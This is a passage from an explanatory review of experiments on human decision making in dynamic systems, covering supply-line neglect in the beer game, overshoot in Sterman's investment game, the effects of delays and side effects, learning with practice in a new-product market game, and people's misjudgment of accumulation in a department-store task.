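The players in this experiment started the trouble themselves. Before anything had changed in their stock, deliveries or incoming orders, 72% of them ordered something other than four cases, and most of these ordered more. Ignoring the supply line can't explain this, because a player who ignores it will still order four cases a week as long as stock stays at its target. Several players said afterwards that they understood the best policy but didn't trust their teammates to follow it, so they wanted some beer in reserve. They could only build a reserve by ordering extra, which immediately put the supplier in backlog.

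Croson and colleagues call this uncertainty about teammates "coordination risk". They tried to reduce it, or its effects, in three ways. The first group heard a public explanation of the best policy, which was to order just enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders up to 16 cases (12 for the factory). The second group heard the same explanation, but each participant played with three computer partners that always followed the policy. The third group heard no explanation but started with 12 cases in stock. The table gives median results without the extreme teams.

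| Condition | $a$ | $b$ | Team cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant demand only | 0.47 | 0.08 | $9,151 |
| Best policy explained | 0.28 | 0.10 | $3,396 |
| Best policy explained, computer partners | 0.24 | 0.14 | $47 |
| 12 cases of starting stock | 0.26 | 0.24 | $1,890 |

Costs fell a great deal in every condition, but none of the increases in $b$ was statistically significant. Even people who had just been told to add outstanding orders to their stock gave those orders about a tenth of the proper weight. The starting stock worked better than the explanation, but a team that kept ordering four cases would have paid $1,152 to store it over the 48 weeks.

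People in the three new conditions seem to have reacted less strongly. The median $a$ fell by about 40% or more in each, though the evidence for each fall is weak when taken alone. Croson and colleagues ran a simulation with the first group's median settings and lowered only $a$, from 0.47 to 0.28. The factory's first peak in orders dropped from 16 cases to 10, and costs fell by 19%. The researchers compare the players to drivers who follow the car in front too closely and have to brake hard whenever it slows. Drivers with more room, or a more predictable driver ahead, can brake gently.

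Distrust does not explain everything, however. With computer partners that could not make a mistake, 69% of participants still departed from four cases without any outside cause. Nine of the 40 participants in this group ordered four cases every week, and Croson and colleagues had to leave them out of the estimates because $a$ and $b$ cannot be estimated from constant orders. The 0.14 therefore describes only the participants who varied their orders, and makes the group as a whole look worse than it was.

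About a fifth of the participants across the experiments also seem to have hoarded, raising their target stock when orders jumped or deliveries slowed. The standard rule used to estimate $b$ assumes a fixed target. If a player raises the target during a shortage and places large orders while the supply line is already full, the estimate of $b$ may be low even if the player has not forgotten the earlier orders. For the other four-fifths, a rule with a changing target did not predict orders significantly better than the standard one, so hoarding is unlikely to account for most of the low values.

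### Shortages did not make players panic

Oliva and Gonçalves expected to find that people overreact to shortages. A backlog costs twice as much as the same amount of stock, and players get upset about it. If players ordered much more aggressively once they ran out, this could cause large swings even among people who kept track of their orders.

The Harvard students did the opposite. While they still had beer, they ordered about a fifth of a case more for every case by which their stock fell. Once they had run out, they ordered about 1.7 cases more than the latest order they had received, whether their backlog was five cases or thirty. Oliva, Abdulla and Gonçalves (2022), in *Do Managers Overreact When in Backlog?*, confirmed with improved methods that people order less aggressively when they have a backlog, and called this "scope neglect".

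There are two accounts of why people do this. In 2005 Oliva and Gonçalves found in simulations that someone who ignores the supply line keeps costs lowest by not responding to the size of a growing backlog. The students' rule cost only 2.5% more than the cheapest rule that used the same information, though it also passed slightly larger swings to the supplier. On this account, the students' policy was sensible for people who ignore the supply line. The 2022 article instead suggests that the emotional effect of a shortage overwhelms careful thought, so that people stop noticing how large it is. Orders alone cannot show which account is right, since both predict the same flat response. One could test them by making a backlog cost more than ten times as much as stock, a level at which a stronger reaction was cheaper in the simulations, and seeing whether players adjust.

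Either way, panic is a poor explanation for the swings in these games. Ignoring the size of a backlog makes orders steadier. If the forgetful manager in the worked example had ignored the size of hers, her stock would have peaked at 48 cases in week 10, instead of 52.

Oliva and Gonçalves think players neglect the supply line because the game does not draw attention to it. Beer on the way costs nothing, the record sheet has no column for it, and players have little time to subtract what they have received from what they have ordered. This may be true of the board game, but it is a less convincing explanation for the experiments with constant demand, where participants had information about outstanding orders, no time limit and, in two of the groups, an instruction to use that information.

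## Failure with full information in the investment and inventory games

Players of the beer game could blame teammates, or customers they never saw. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), Sterman removed both excuses with a one-person game. The screen shows every quantity in a simulated economy, the player can graph everything that has happened so far, and there is no time limit. The player doesn't know what outside customers will order in future, but those orders change only once.

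### An industry that buys its own products

The player runs an economy's whole capital sector, the industry that makes machines and factories. Makers of consumer goods order capital from it, and so does the sector itself, because it needs machines to make machines. Each turn represents two years, in which a tenth of the sector's own capital wears out. The player's only decision each turn is how much capital to order for the sector.

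At the start, the sector can produce 500 units a turn. The goods makers order 450 and the player needs 50 for replacements, so supply and demand balance. In the third turn the goods makers raise their orders to 500 and keep them there for the rest of the 36-turn game. The score is the average gap, in either direction, between capacity and demand, which here means all the orders waiting to be filled. A lower score is better.

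Adding 50 units of capacity isn't enough, because a larger sector has more capital to replace. The sector balances when its capacity covers the goods makers' 500 units plus a tenth of the capacity itself, or about 556 units.

Getting there is awkward because the player's orders join the same queue as everyone else's. An order for 100 units immediately adds 100 to demand, and if capacity is short, only part of it arrives in the next turn. The table applies the rules Sterman describes to one sequence of orders that earns the best possible score, 19. (His own best sequence is slightly different, with a largest order of 260.)

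| Turns since demand rose | Demand | Capacity | Gap | Player's order |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 550 | 500 | 50 | 275 |
| 2 | 825 | 495 | 330 | 0 |
| 3 | 830 | 614 | 216 | 0 |
| 4 | 716 | 635 | 81 | 15 |
| 5 | 595 | 597 | −2 | 56 |
| 6 | 556 | 556 | 0 | 56 |

The player places the right order in the first turn, and the gap between demand and capacity grows more than sixfold. Someone who judged the order by this result would think it a bad mistake or order more. The best response is to order nothing for two turns, while demand exceeds capacity by hundreds of units. Sterman remarks that people find it hard to stop ordering when the gap is largest.

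Continuing to order 50 units would be worse, though. The sector would get only 45 of them in the first turn of the shortage. Its capacity would then shrink a little every turn while the queue grew, and by the same arithmetic the final score would be roughly 1,500.

### Forty-nine players and four recoveries

Sterman's 49 participants were MIT students of management and engineering, economists and other scientists, and executives with experience of investment decisions, including several company presidents. Their average score was 591, or 432 without one person who scored 8,229. The best (lowest) score was 78, about four times the optimum. Most participants did much better than they would have by doing nothing, but far worse than the optimum.

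Only four participants brought the sector back into balance before the game ended. This is stronger evidence of failure than the average score, because they could restore balance by any route and had more than 60 simulated years in which the goods makers' orders never changed.

Trial 16, with a score of 479, was typical. The participant responded to the rise in demand by ordering 150 units in year 4. This order raised demand further, and the participant kept ordering more, up to 500 units in year 10. Unfilled orders piled up until demand reached 1,590 units in year 12. The participant was already cutting orders by then, but capital ordered earlier kept arriving. Between years 14 and 16, capacity overtook demand, and demand collapsed as the sector cleared its backlog. Capacity eventually passed 1,600 units, more than three times its starting level, after an initial rise of only 10% in total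 demand. The participant stopped ordering and waited 24 years for the surplus to wear out, then let capacity fall too low and set off a second cycle about as large as the first.

The second cycle is harder to excuse, because by then the participants had seen one boom and had decades to prepare. In trial 5, the participant ordered nothing for most of years 20 to 56. By year 58 capacity had fallen to 570, and 60 units were about to wear out. The participant sensibly ordered 60 replacements. But demand had stood at 500 only because the participant wasn't ordering anything, so the new order raised it to 560 just as capacity dropped to 510, and the shortage returned. The participant seems to have aimed for enough capacity to meet current demand, forgetting that the sector would also have to supply its own replacements.

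Many participants were surprised not to receive all the capital they had ordered, and confused when ordering more seemed to widen the gap. They were shocked when demand then fell away just as they thought they had caught up, even though all three events resulted from their own orders.

Sterman fitted much the same ordering rule as in the beer game, and it accounted for 85% of the variation in orders across all participants. In 27 of the 49 trials, he found no reliable sign that the participant took the supply line into account. The supply line was on the screen throughout, so the neglect is harder to explain by a missing column on a record sheet. Participants who tried to close the gap faster, or gave less weight to the supply line, tended to score worse. When Sterman simulated the fitted rules, those for about a fifth of participants produced chaos, meaning swings that neither die out nor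 settle into a repeating pattern.

Sterman then ran the rule with the participants' average settings in two versions of the economy. In the full version, it produced large cycles like theirs. In the other, he cut the link between the player's orders and demand, and the same rule restored balance quickly, without swings. He concludes that the rule is reasonable for a single small firm, whose orders hardly affect the market. The participants, however, used it in an economy where their own orders made up much of the demand.

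The simulation supports this explanation but doesn't isolate it. Cutting the link also held the delivery time constant, whereas in the full version it grows longer whenever capacity is short. The improvement could come from removing the effect on demand, from the constant delay, or from both. The simulation also can't show whether people would have kept the same settings in the easier economy.

### Side effects of different strengths

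Researchers had to vary the features of a task separately to find out which ones caused the failures. Paich and Sterman (1992) pointed out in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* that earlier studies had often not done this, so other causes remained possible.

Diehl (1989) ran an early experiment at MIT, *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*. Participants adjusted a firm's production over 30 rounds to keep its inventory at a target while sales drifted up and down at random. Costs grew with the square of the gap between inventory and target, and changing production also cost money. Production affected sales, and Diehl varied the strength and delay of this effect.

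When the side effect has a strength of +0.6, making ten more units raises sales by six, so inventory gains only four units once the side effect sets in. This works against the player, much as ordering capital does in Sterman's game. With a strength of −0.6, making ten more units reduces sales by six, so inventory gains 16 units and a player who ignores the side effect overshoots. The side effect could come at once, or after two or four rounds. Diehl told the participants its strength and delay before each trial.

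Thirteen students began the experiment, and the nine who finished each played every combination, in different orders. The table shows the lowest possible cost divided by their actual cost, so a perfect player would score 1. Diehl adjusted the figures for practice.

| Delay of the side effect | −0.6 | −0.3 | None | +0.3 | +0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No delay | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
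| Two rounds | 0.45 | 0.67 | – | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Four rounds | 0.44 | 0.55 | – | 0.66 | 0.49 |

People scored lower when side effects were stronger, whether those effects were positive or negative. Scores averaged 0.70 without a side effect, about 0.6 with a weak one and just under 0.5 with a strong one. The evidence is weaker for positive side effects, where the result fell short of the usual standard of significance. Diehl suggests that people adjusted their decisions too little as the side effect grew stronger. The length of the delay made almost no difference, with average scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.53.

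Nine people are too few to rule out an effect of delay. The experiment also delayed only the side effect. A change in production reached the inventory immediately, so participants could see the main result of each decision without waiting, unlike a bather waiting for hot water or a manager waiting for a beer delivery.

### Longer delays without longer thought

Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, used another inventory game to test combinations of three lengths of delay and five strengths of side effect. This time participants did worse with longer delays and with stronger side effects. Because the experimenters deliberately varied both, the difficulty of the task itself was a more likely cause of the poorer results than a distracting screen or a confusing story.

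Stronger side effects and longer delays made the games harder, but participants' decision times didn't grow in proportion to the strength of the side effects or increase with longer delays. They also decided faster with practice. Hsiao and Richardson reason that people searching for the best rule would need longer when it is harder to find, so the participants either overlooked the added difficulty or failed to act on it. Participants may instead have noticed the difficulty but had no idea what further thought would achieve. We can't tell from decision times alone which explanation is right.

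Delay made people slower in Brehmer's 1990 fire experiment. Hsiao and Richardson note that Brehmer only compared delay with no delay, whereas Diehl and Sterman varied the length of the delay in steps. Hsiao and Richardson speculate that people may be unable to manage delays beyond a certain length, but neither experiment tested this.

### Delay as the only difficulty

In *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, Özgün and Barlas (2012) tested each difficulty on a separate group. Their 24 engineering students managed a stock of T-shirts for 40 simulated days. Everyone began and ended with a plain version of the game, where daily sales varied slightly around a steady average, production responded at once, and the player had to bring the stock to 200 and keep it there. In between, eight students played eight versions with a delay, eight played versions with a nonlinear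 response, and eight played versions with feedback between stock, sales and production.

The researchers measured how far each player's stock was from the target and subtracted the deviation that even perfect play couldn't avoid. The subtraction matters most for the delayed versions, because the stock moves away from the target for some days before any decision can take effect.

Only delay made the students play worse. They typically saw their stock rising, cut production to the minimum and kept it there because nothing seemed to happen. The stock then fell well below the target, and they overcorrected. The delayed games went much worse than the final plain game (p = 0.00002). The evidence that they went worse than the first plain game was weaker (p = 0.08), but the students had practised less when they played that game, which should have made a harmful effect of delay harder to detect.

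Özgün and Barlas varied both the length of the delay, from two to 11 days, and its type. In a first-order delay, production starts to change soon after the decision and approaches the new level gradually, which resembles a time constant. In a discrete delay, which is pure dead time, nothing changes until the full time has passed, and then the whole change comes at once. Two other types lay in between. The delay's length mattered little when production responded gradually from the start, but it mattered more as the response came closer to dead time. A player who sees even a small early response has some evidence that the decision is working, and less reason to repeat it.

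These students knew there was a delay but not its length or type, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done with full information. Özgün and Barlas partly attribute the poor results to this missing information. It also weakens the comparison with perfect play, because a computer calculated that benchmark using the exact delay.

The students rated the game as more difficult when the delays were longer and when they were closer to dead time. If Diehl and Sterman's participants also noticed the added difficulty, their unchanged decision times would not be a sign of overconfidence. Playing with delays did not improve the students' later performance in the plain game, while the other two groups did better than on their first attempt.

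### When side effects do harm

Nonlinearity made no measurable difference in the T-shirt game, even in an extreme version where production hardly responded to some changes in the player's decision and changed sharply with others. Feedback made no reliable difference either. This seems to contradict Diehl, but the structure of the two games may explain the discrepancy.

In the T-shirt game, a stock above the target raises sales, and a company rule raises production to match. The extra sales bring the stock down, but the extra production pushes it further from the target. Both effects vanish when the stock is at the target. Since the players' decisions took effect at once, they reached it within days and had little trouble afterwards. With weak feedback they did better than in the plain game, apparently because the extra sales helped to reduce a surplus. A 1980 experiment by Mackinnon and Wearing,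 reviewed by Hsiao and Richardson, similarly found that people managed a simulated welfare agency better when its parts affected one another.

Diehl's players could never settle in this way. Their sales followed a random path, so they had to keep changing production, and each change set off the side effect again. Scores were therefore worse when side effects were strong, even when nothing was delayed. The two experiments are compatible if side effects worsen scores mainly when something keeps the player from reaching the target and staying there.

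A delay can do this, so the combination may be worse than either difficulty alone. Özgün and Barlas didn't test combinations. Every student played one game that combined a delay, nonlinearity and strong feedback, but only as a reference point for rating the difficulty of the others. In Sterman's investment game, the side effect also lengthens the delay. When the player in the table orders 275 units, demand rises so far above capacity that the sector can fill only 60% of its orders in the next turn. At that rate, an order takes about 1.7 turns to arrive instead of one. A player who responds to the late delivery by ordering again makes the wait even longer.

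## What repeated practice taught in the new-product game

Sterman's investors and beer teams played only once, and people who do badly at a first attempt may just need practice. Paich and Sterman therefore had students play a game five times. The game was about a familiar business problem, a new product whose sales boom and then collapse. Atari's sales, for example, grew from $35 million in 1976 to more than $2 billion a year in the early 1980s, and the company then lost $539 million in one year.

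### From launch to saturation

The player runs one of two firms that launch similar products at the same time, and the computer runs the other. Each quarter for ten simulated years, the player sets a price and a target for production capacity. Recommendations from recent buyers create a reinforcing loop, so sales accelerate until few potential customers are left. Sales then drop to the rate at which owners replace worn-out products.

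Capacity takes an average of four quarters to reach its target, whether the player is building or cutting. Some of the change comes sooner and some later, so the delay is a time constant rather than dead time. When capacity falls short of orders, customers wait longer and more of them choose the competitor. The firm also pays for any factories that sit idle. The player therefore has to build before the boom and start cutting while sales still look excellent.

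The player's decisions also affect the boom. A firm that expands quickly can supply more customers, who then recommend the product, so the market fills up sooner. Low prices also speed this up by bringing in more buyers. Firms have a good reason to grow, since variable costs per unit fall by 20% each time a firm doubles the total it has produced. But a firm that expands quickly to get this saving makes the collapse earlier and steeper.

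One student began his first game with a plan to grow at the same pace as the market. Sales kept beating his forecasts, so he raised his capacity target to 500,000 units a quarter, then to a million and then to 1.5 million, vowing each time never to add any more. He later raised it to five million. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million in quarter 12, but his capacity kept rising until quarter 18, when it reached 3.7 million just as orders hit their lowest point. By quarter 21 he had lost $475 million and written "fire the CEO" in his log. His overall profits were still 14% above the average.

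### Five markets and a simple rule

The 122 players were mostly MBA students taking an MIT course on system dynamics, the study of feedback and accumulation. They played at home over ten days with no time limit on decisions. The screen showed 19 variables, and players could graph the history of any of them. They earned extra course credit in proportion to their profits and kept a strategy log that counted towards their grade.

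Each student played five markets, which differed in the strength of word of mouth and in how often owners replaced the product. Both factors ranged from half to double a middle value. Strong word of mouth makes sales grow faster and peak earlier, and infrequent replacement makes the later drop in sales deeper. Each student played the markets in one of five orders, so that later games were not systematically easier.

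Paich and Sterman compared the players with a rule for setting target capacity, $C^*$:

$$C^* = 0.5\,D\,(1+g)^{2.88}\left(\frac{B}{C}\right)^{0.83}$$

$D$ is the whole industry's latest quarterly sales, $g$ is their latest growth rate, $B$ is the firm's backlog of orders and $C$ is its current capacity. Suppose the industry sold a million units last quarter, 10% more than the quarter before, and the firm's backlog equals its capacity. The rule starts from half the market, 500,000 units, and raises the target to about 658,000 to allow for growth. If the backlog were 20% above capacity, the target would be about 766,000. The price is always 25% above the unit cost.

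The rule does not account for the coming saturation, and Paich and Sterman expected players to beat it. But the researchers had chosen its two exponents by searching for the most profitable values in the same five markets, an advantage no first-time player had.

Players' profits averaged less than 24% of this benchmark, and the rule earned more than the player in 492 of 565 games (87%). The averages below come from the paper's regression equation and show profit as a share of the benchmark in the four extreme markets.

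| | Weak word of mouth | Strong word of mouth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Frequent replacement | 69% | 63% |
| Infrequent replacement | 14% | −52% |

Word of mouth hardly mattered when owners replaced the product often, because sales then fell only a little after the boom. When owners rarely replaced it, strong word of mouth turned a small profit into a large loss. In that market the students lost an average of $121 million, while the benchmark was a profit of $229 million.

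### Better scores, same weakness

Players' average profit rose from 13% of the benchmark in the first game to 63% in the fifth. These figures are hard to reconcile with an overall average of under 24%, and the regression gives a lower range, from about −12% to 54%. The higher figures probably come from dividing average profit by average benchmark profit, which gives less weight to markets where the benchmark earned little. Practice helped a great deal by either measure, but profits were no higher in the fifth game than in the fourth. Only 17% of players beat the benchmark in their last game, up from under 4% in their first.

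Paich and Sterman (1993) found no sign that the students improved most in the markets where feedback was strong, as they should have if they had been learning to manage it. They reported that experience did not reduce the harm done by "feedback complexity".

However, this test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from practice, because scores varied so much. Going by the paper's error figures, if the harm from infrequent replacement had fallen steadily by half between the first game and the fifth, the test would have missed the decline more than half the time. The evidence shows that practice did not remove the harm, though it may have reduced it.

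Many players in a larger experiment from 1998 seem to have improved with practice, although average performance did not improve significantly. *Explaining Capacity Overshoot and Price War*, by Langley, Paich and Sterman, analysed 253 players, including 27 executives, who each played five games against competitors with various pricing strategies. A few enormous losses, many of them against a competitor that cut prices to win market share, strongly influenced the averages. Against a competitor that simply added a margin to its costs, like the one in the original game, players went from −82% of the benchmark in the first game to 67% in the fifth. The share of players who beat the benchmark in any market also rose, from about 5% in the first game to 26.5% in the fourth. (The paper gives 3.1% for the fifth, which doesn't fit its overall figure of 17.9% and is probably a misprint.)

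### Remembering the last market

To find out what the students had learned, Paich and Sterman fitted a version of the benchmark rule to each player's decisions in each game. They added the market size the player seemed to expect before the game began. In the fitted rule, a player's forecast is a weighted geometric average of this expectation and current demand. The weight on current demand ranges from 0, where the player ignores what customers are doing now, to 1, where the player ignores past games.

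The capacity rule accounted for 87% of the variation in players' targets. The table shows how its average values changed.

| What the target responds to | Benchmark | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current demand | 1 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Recent growth in demand | 2.88 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Backlog relative to capacity | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Sales the player expected to aim for (units a quarter) | – | about 300,000 | nearly 900,000 |

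When a player's market doubles in size and nothing else changes, the player raises the capacity target by about 40% with a weight of 0.49, but by only 25% with a weight of 0.32. The benchmark rule would double the target. By the fifth game, then, players were responding less to current demand, and they had also tripled their estimate of how much they would eventually sell.

Players learned to pay more attention to their backlog, but they still almost ignored growth, even though new capacity took a year to arrive. Paich and Sterman call this strategy "ballistic" because the player aims at the start and does little to correct the course. In the final game, one student quickly built capacity of about two million units, the level he expected replacement sales to reach, and kept it there until quarter 30, although orders passed five million before then.

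Remembering roughly where sales had settled was useful in these games because all five had the same number of potential customers. A player who did so could avoid both the tiny factories of the first game and some of the panic building that followed. This memory was less useful for telling a fast boom from a slow one, which requires attention to how quickly the current market is growing. That would explain why scores rose while strong feedback continued to hurt performance.

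Players learned even less about pricing. When a firm can't fill its orders, a higher price brings in more money per unit and slows the boom. Yet Paich and Sterman's players hardly changed their prices in response to shortages, even in the fifth game. Langley and colleagues found that most players in the sample they analysed cut prices slightly when customers had to wait longer. The researchers showed that this would be the best response if price had no effect on the waiting time, but in the game a lower price attracts more orders and makes the wait longer. The players may have left this loop out of their reasoning, but Langley and colleagues could not confirm this because they had no record of what players were thinking as they played.

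### Surface and structure

Paich and Sterman distinguish two kinds of learning, either of which can raise scores. Surface learning means knowing a task's particular values, such as that demand reached about two million units last time. Structural learning means understanding the feedback loops, delays and accumulations that produced those values.

A player with only surface knowledge would be in trouble with a product that had a tenth as many potential customers, because building two million units of capacity would be ruinous. Structural knowledge, such as the lesson that faster growth brings earlier saturation, would still apply because the relationships stay the same even when all the numbers change. For example, if the number of owners doubles every quarter, a market that is 25% full has at most two quarters of such growth left, whether the product is a snowmobile or a games console.

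Paich and Sterman inferred surface learning from the fitted rules and from the lack of extra improvement in difficult markets, but they did not test transfer to a new product. Gary and Wood, in *Mental Models, Decision Making and Performance in Complex Tasks*, measured structural knowledge more directly. In their study, 63 MBA students played a modified version of the game six times, three to learn it and three after a questionnaire, and 43 of them returned 15 weeks later to play three more games. Each student faced the same market every time. One group played a simpler version with no competitor, while the other group's version had a competitor, an extra marketing decision, and the word-of-mouth and replacement settings of Paich and Sterman's most difficult market.

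Players' scores in the simpler version rose from 43% of the benchmark in the first game to 75% in the sixth. Scores in the harder version rose from −34% to 26%, mostly in the first three games. Players' decision rules also soon stopped changing. The benchmark was demanding because its capacity always matched demand, but Gary and Wood obtained similar results with other benchmarks. The harder group's low scores are surprising because the market was the same in every game, which should have made surface knowledge more useful than in Paich and Sterman's experiment. Players evidently could not work out when to build capacity, or how their own prices would change the boom, just by remembering the market's eventual size.

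The questionnaire asked which variables in the game affected which others, and in what direction. Students answered 52% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Those who knew more earned more in the later games, including those 15 weeks later, even after Gary and Wood allowed for the difficulty of the version, general ability and confidence. Gary and Wood add in the published version of the study, *Mental models, decision rules, and performance heterogeneity*, that knowing the system's key principles was enough, even without accurate knowledge of the whole system.

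The link between structural knowledge and profits supports the idea that such knowledge helps, but doesn't prove that it caused the higher profits. Knowledge was about as closely related to profits in the second and third games, before the questionnaire, as in the three games after it. Good players may have learned the structure because their firms survived long enough for them to see it, or some other skill may have produced both the knowledge and the profits.

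Structural knowledge is also of little use to someone who doesn't recognise where it applies. In one experiment in *Enhancing mental models, analogical transfer, and performance in strategic decision making* (Gary, Wood and Pillinger, 2012), 96 students managed a production team and then a cricket team, in simulations with the same underlying structure. Only 42% of the students realised this, according to Gary and Wood's 2016 slides, *Unpacking Mental Models through Lab Experiments*. Those who did better in the first simulation also did better in the second, so some knowledge may have transferred without students noticing the similarity, though general ability could also explain part of the link.

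### Twenty rounds of the beer game

Other researchers thought that five games might not be enough practice. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* (2006), Fu and Gonzalez had 20 people each play the beer game 20 times, for 52 simulated weeks per game. Each person placed 1,040 orders, compared with 190 sets of decisions in Paich and Sterman's experiment. Participants played the distributor, while the computer played the other three positions and simply passed on the orders it received. Before starting, everyone had to repeat a short practice game until they kept their costs and stock within set limits, which took an average of 3.4 attempts.

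Weekly demand began at four cases, rose to eight, returned to four, fell to two and went back to four. Fu and Gonzalez moved the changes by up to two weeks from game to game so that players could not memorise the exact weeks. The average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the 11th and $91 in the 20th. A player who kept about 3.5 cases in stock every week with no backlog would also pay $91. The peak in average stock fell from about 30 cases to under five.

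Half of the participants thought aloud during the first, 11th and 20th games. Fu and Gonzalez counted what these participants mentioned when deciding how much to order.

| Average number of mentions | Game 1 | Game 11 | Game 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Orders from the wholesaler | 17.9 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Own stock or backlog | 16.9 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Supply line | 2.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Demand at the retailer | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
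| Plans or predictions | 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

At first, people talked mostly about what had just been ordered and what was in the storeroom. With practice, they mentioned the supply line three times as often, although they mentioned less information overall. Sterman's players neglected the supply line, and accounting for it helps a distributor whatever customers do, so the change looks like structural learning.

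In a second experiment, another 20 people played with a simpler screen that showed only the wholesaler's orders, the player's own stock and backlog, the supply line and the demand at the retailer. Their first game cost an average of $218, compared with $372 in the first experiment. Their costs fell to $157 in the 11th game and $86 in the 20th, about the same as with the full screen. Fu and Gonzalez conclude that beginners have trouble working out which information matters, and that the first group needed about ten games to do so. The simpler screen may also have helped by drawing attention to the supply line, since it showed few other numbers.

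Players probably improved partly because they remembered the demand pattern. Even when the changes moved by a week or two, players could still learn that demand would rise to eight and later fall to two. Fu and Gonzalez's example of planning is a player saying that demand will increase in a few weeks. Someone new to the pattern would have had little basis for that prediction.

Martin, Gonzalez and Lebiere's *Learning to Make Decisions in Dynamic Environments*, a forerunner of the study, shows this kind of memory more clearly. It analysed 11 people who played 20 games in which demand always jumped from four cases to eight in the same week. Costs fell until about the ninth game, by which time players were building up stock before the jump. They saw no warning of it on their screens, so they must have remembered it from earlier games. Their stock also swung less after the jump, particularly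 by the 20th game, which suggests they had also become better at correcting a shortage without ordering too much.

### How far the results conflict

Fu and Gonzalez use their findings to reject the view that people lack the "cognitive machinery" for dynamic systems. Their evidence does count against that view if it means that people can't learn to control any system with delays. Paich and Sterman's conclusion was narrower. Their players also improved, but not by more when feedback was stronger. Fu and Gonzalez never varied the strength of feedback, so their experiments can't contradict that finding.

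The distributor's task was also much easier. It required one decision a week, and the computer partners never amplified an order. The distributor had to manage a delay, but no reinforcing loop made mistakes grow. Nothing the player did affected demand, whereas a player in the new-product game speeds up the boom by cutting prices or expanding.

Human partners would have made the beer game harder to learn. In *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, Wu and Katok (2005) tested 192 people in teams of four, with the supply line displayed on each player's screen. Players who practised their own positions for 20 game weeks did not eliminate the bullwhip effect, but practice at running the whole chain combined with a team discussion reduced it markedly. But 20 weeks is less than half the length of one of Fu and Gonzalez's games, so these teams might have improved with more practice.

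The number of games explains some of the difference in results, but probably not all of it. Martin and colleagues' players kept improving after the fifth game, when Paich and Sterman's players had to stop. But in Gary and Wood's harder market, most of the improvement came in the first three of nine games.

The two studies also measured success differently. Fu and Gonzalez compared players with their own first attempts, and costs fell by 76% in one experiment and 61% in the other. They did not calculate a benchmark, so it is unclear how much more players could have improved. Paich and Sterman's players would also look successful if judged only by their improvement from 13% to 63%.

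The experiments suggest that people can learn to control a fairly simple delayed system through long practice in similar conditions, and that some of them begin to keep track of the supply line. It is still uncertain whether they could use this in different conditions. A further experiment could compare Fu and Gonzalez's practised players with beginners, using an unfamiliar demand pattern and a longer delivery time. Practised players who had learned to count the supply line should keep most of their advantage, while those who had mainly remembered when to expect more orders should lose it.

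## Judging how quantities accumulate

In the beer and investment games, people lost track of accumulating quantities while also coping with delays and side effects. But people misjudge accumulation even when they have nothing to control and results aren't delayed. Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman (2000) showed MIT graduate students a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and draining out, then asked them to sketch how the amount of water in the tub changed. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) reports that fewer than half of the students got it right, although the flows followed simple patterns. In a companion task, people had to work out a firm's bank balance from graphs of its receipts and spending. In both tasks, many of the wrong sketches had the same shape as the flows.

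Both tasks depend on one rule:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + I_t - O_t$$

The current stock, $S_t$, is the previous stock plus the inflow, $I_t$, minus the outflow, $O_t$. It rises whenever the inflow is larger than the outflow, even if the inflow is shrinking.

### People in a department store

Cronin and colleagues gave 173 students on a graduate course at MIT a task that required no drawing. All the students had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A graph showed how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. The students had about ten minutes to answer four questions, and any answer within a minute of the right one counted as correct.

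| Question | Right answer | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| When did the most people enter? | Minute 4 | 96% |
| When did the most people leave? | Minute 21 | 95% |
| When were the most people in the store? | Minute 13 | 44% |
| When were the fewest people in the store? | Minute 30 | 31% |

The last two questions need no arithmetic. More people enter than leave until the two lines cross at minute 13, and more leave than enter after that, so the store is fullest at minute 13 and emptiest at either the start or the end. The area between the lines is twice as large after minute 13 as before it, so the store loses more people than it had gained and is emptiest at the end.

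Almost all the students could read the graph, but 29% thought the store was fullest at minute 8, when it was filling fastest, and 30% thought it was emptiest at minute 17, when it was emptying fastest. Another 17% ticked a box to say that the fullest minute could not be determined, and 25% did so for the emptiest.

### Simpler data, incentives and feedback

The students may have had too much data, so Cronin and colleagues cut the period to 12 minutes for a later class. With a line graph, 52% found the fullest minute and 41% the emptiest, which was not significantly better than before. Students who read the same numbers in a table or a paragraph of text did about as well as those with the line graph.

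Students with a bar graph did best, with 69% correct on the fullest minute and 55% on the emptiest. Cronin and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the display matters, because the difference between the bar graph and the line graph was not statistically significant. But they did not compare the bar graph with the original task, in which 44% of students identified the fullest minute. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, although the two groups took the course in different years. A short, clear display may therefore help considerably, but 45% of the students who had one still got the emptiest minute wrong.

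A more familiar story made no clear difference. Undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University did about equally badly whether the original graph described a store, a bathtub or the distance between two cars. But each story was tested on only 13 to 18 people, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

Incentives did not help either. At George Mason University, 32 business undergraduates could leave once they had answered all four questions correctly, and otherwise had to stay for up to an hour. On their first attempt, 16% identified the minute when occupancy was highest, compared with 19% of a group without this incentive.

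The students with the incentive also learned immediately which of their answers were wrong, but not why. This outcome feedback taught them little at first. Of the 27 who had misidentified the fullest minute, only four got it right on the second attempt. By the sixth attempt, 81% of the group had found it, but some may have done so by trying one conspicuous point on the graph after another. The other six students never found it.

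Another 37 George Mason students began with a warm-up exercise. Every minute, ten people entered an initially empty store and five left, and the students had to write down how many were inside after each of the first five minutes. Eighteen got this wrong, and most of them wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. None of the 18 could then use a simple graph to find the minute when the store held the most people, and about half of the students who had done the warm-up correctly also failed. Apparently some students didn't know how a stock builds up, while others knew but didn't apply it.

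### The correlation heuristic

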